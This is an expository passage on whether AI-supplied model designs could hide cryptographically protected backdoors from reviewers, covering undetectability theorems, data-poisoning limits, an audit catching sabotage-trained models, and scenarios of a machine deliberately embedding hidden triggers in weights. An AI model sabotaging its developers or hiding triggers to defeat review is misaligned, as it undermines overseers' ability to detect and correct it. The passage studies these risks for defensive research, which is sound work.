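A defender who does extra computation after seeing an input can resist some attacks that would defeat every fixed model. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved this in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* for certain tasks with many valid answers, where the attacks are inputs designed to make an honest model fail. Suppose the defender can use 10^12 operations for training and the published model uses 1,000 to answer. Ignoring smaller factors, about a million extra operations per batch of inputs protect against attackers who can perform 10^12. Without the extra computation, attackers who perform about 10^9 can defeat any published model. The tasks are artificial,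 and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the defender controls the extra computation, so a reviewer could not leave it to the agent under suspicion.

### Whether the theorems apply to real designs

Some of the researchers behind these theorems doubt that real models contain anything like the programs in their proofs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier hidden triggers based on iO as far from practical. The 2022 undetectability theorems focus on relatively simple models, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* noted in 2023. Ankur Moitra, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told the magazine that he hoped the work would lead to results about deeper models.

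Kaneko's result supports these doubts for models whose designers can influence only the labels. The obstacle from iO never arises for these models. Kaneko adds that every known cryptographic trigger enters the model by a route other than the labels, and that no known attack through training data has used such a route to make its trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

Other arguments suggest that a designer doesn't need cryptography to hide a design's behavior. Christiano and colleagues consider it "much more plausible" that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Reviewers already struggle to understand networks that nobody has tried to disguise, and in the auditing experiments, investigators often missed planted behavior that had no cryptographic protection. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that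 a person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the three saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing.

Informal opacity is a weaker barrier than a cryptographic one. Researchers have proved that some networks are hard to understand, but nobody has proved this for a typical trained network. Better tools may let a reviewer read a model next year that they can't read now, whereas a trigger protected by LWE would stay hidden until someone found a much better attack on LWE. The iO theorems are therefore poor evidence about how long ordinary networks will remain unreadable.

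A capable machine that writes a design directly could also deliberately use cryptographic constructions that ordinary training would never produce. It wouldn't need iO, since compute-and-compare obfuscators and Bogdanov and colleagues' hidden triggers in deep networks both work without it. Kaneko also cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

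Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof are contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have often turned into real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The comparison shows that a strong incentive can make an unlikely weakness matter. It is less informative about hidden triggers, since the attacker exploited a mistake in public, unobfuscated code.

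How much the theorems matter depends on what the designer controls. If a machine writes readable code around a model from an independent supplier, it has few places to put cryptographic machinery without a careful reviewer questioning it. If it only labels training data, Kaneko's theorem limits what it can hide. The theorems matter most when a machine supplies finished weights with no record that anyone can check, because the reviewer then can't treat unreadability as a warning sign or rule out that the machine set the weights deliberately.
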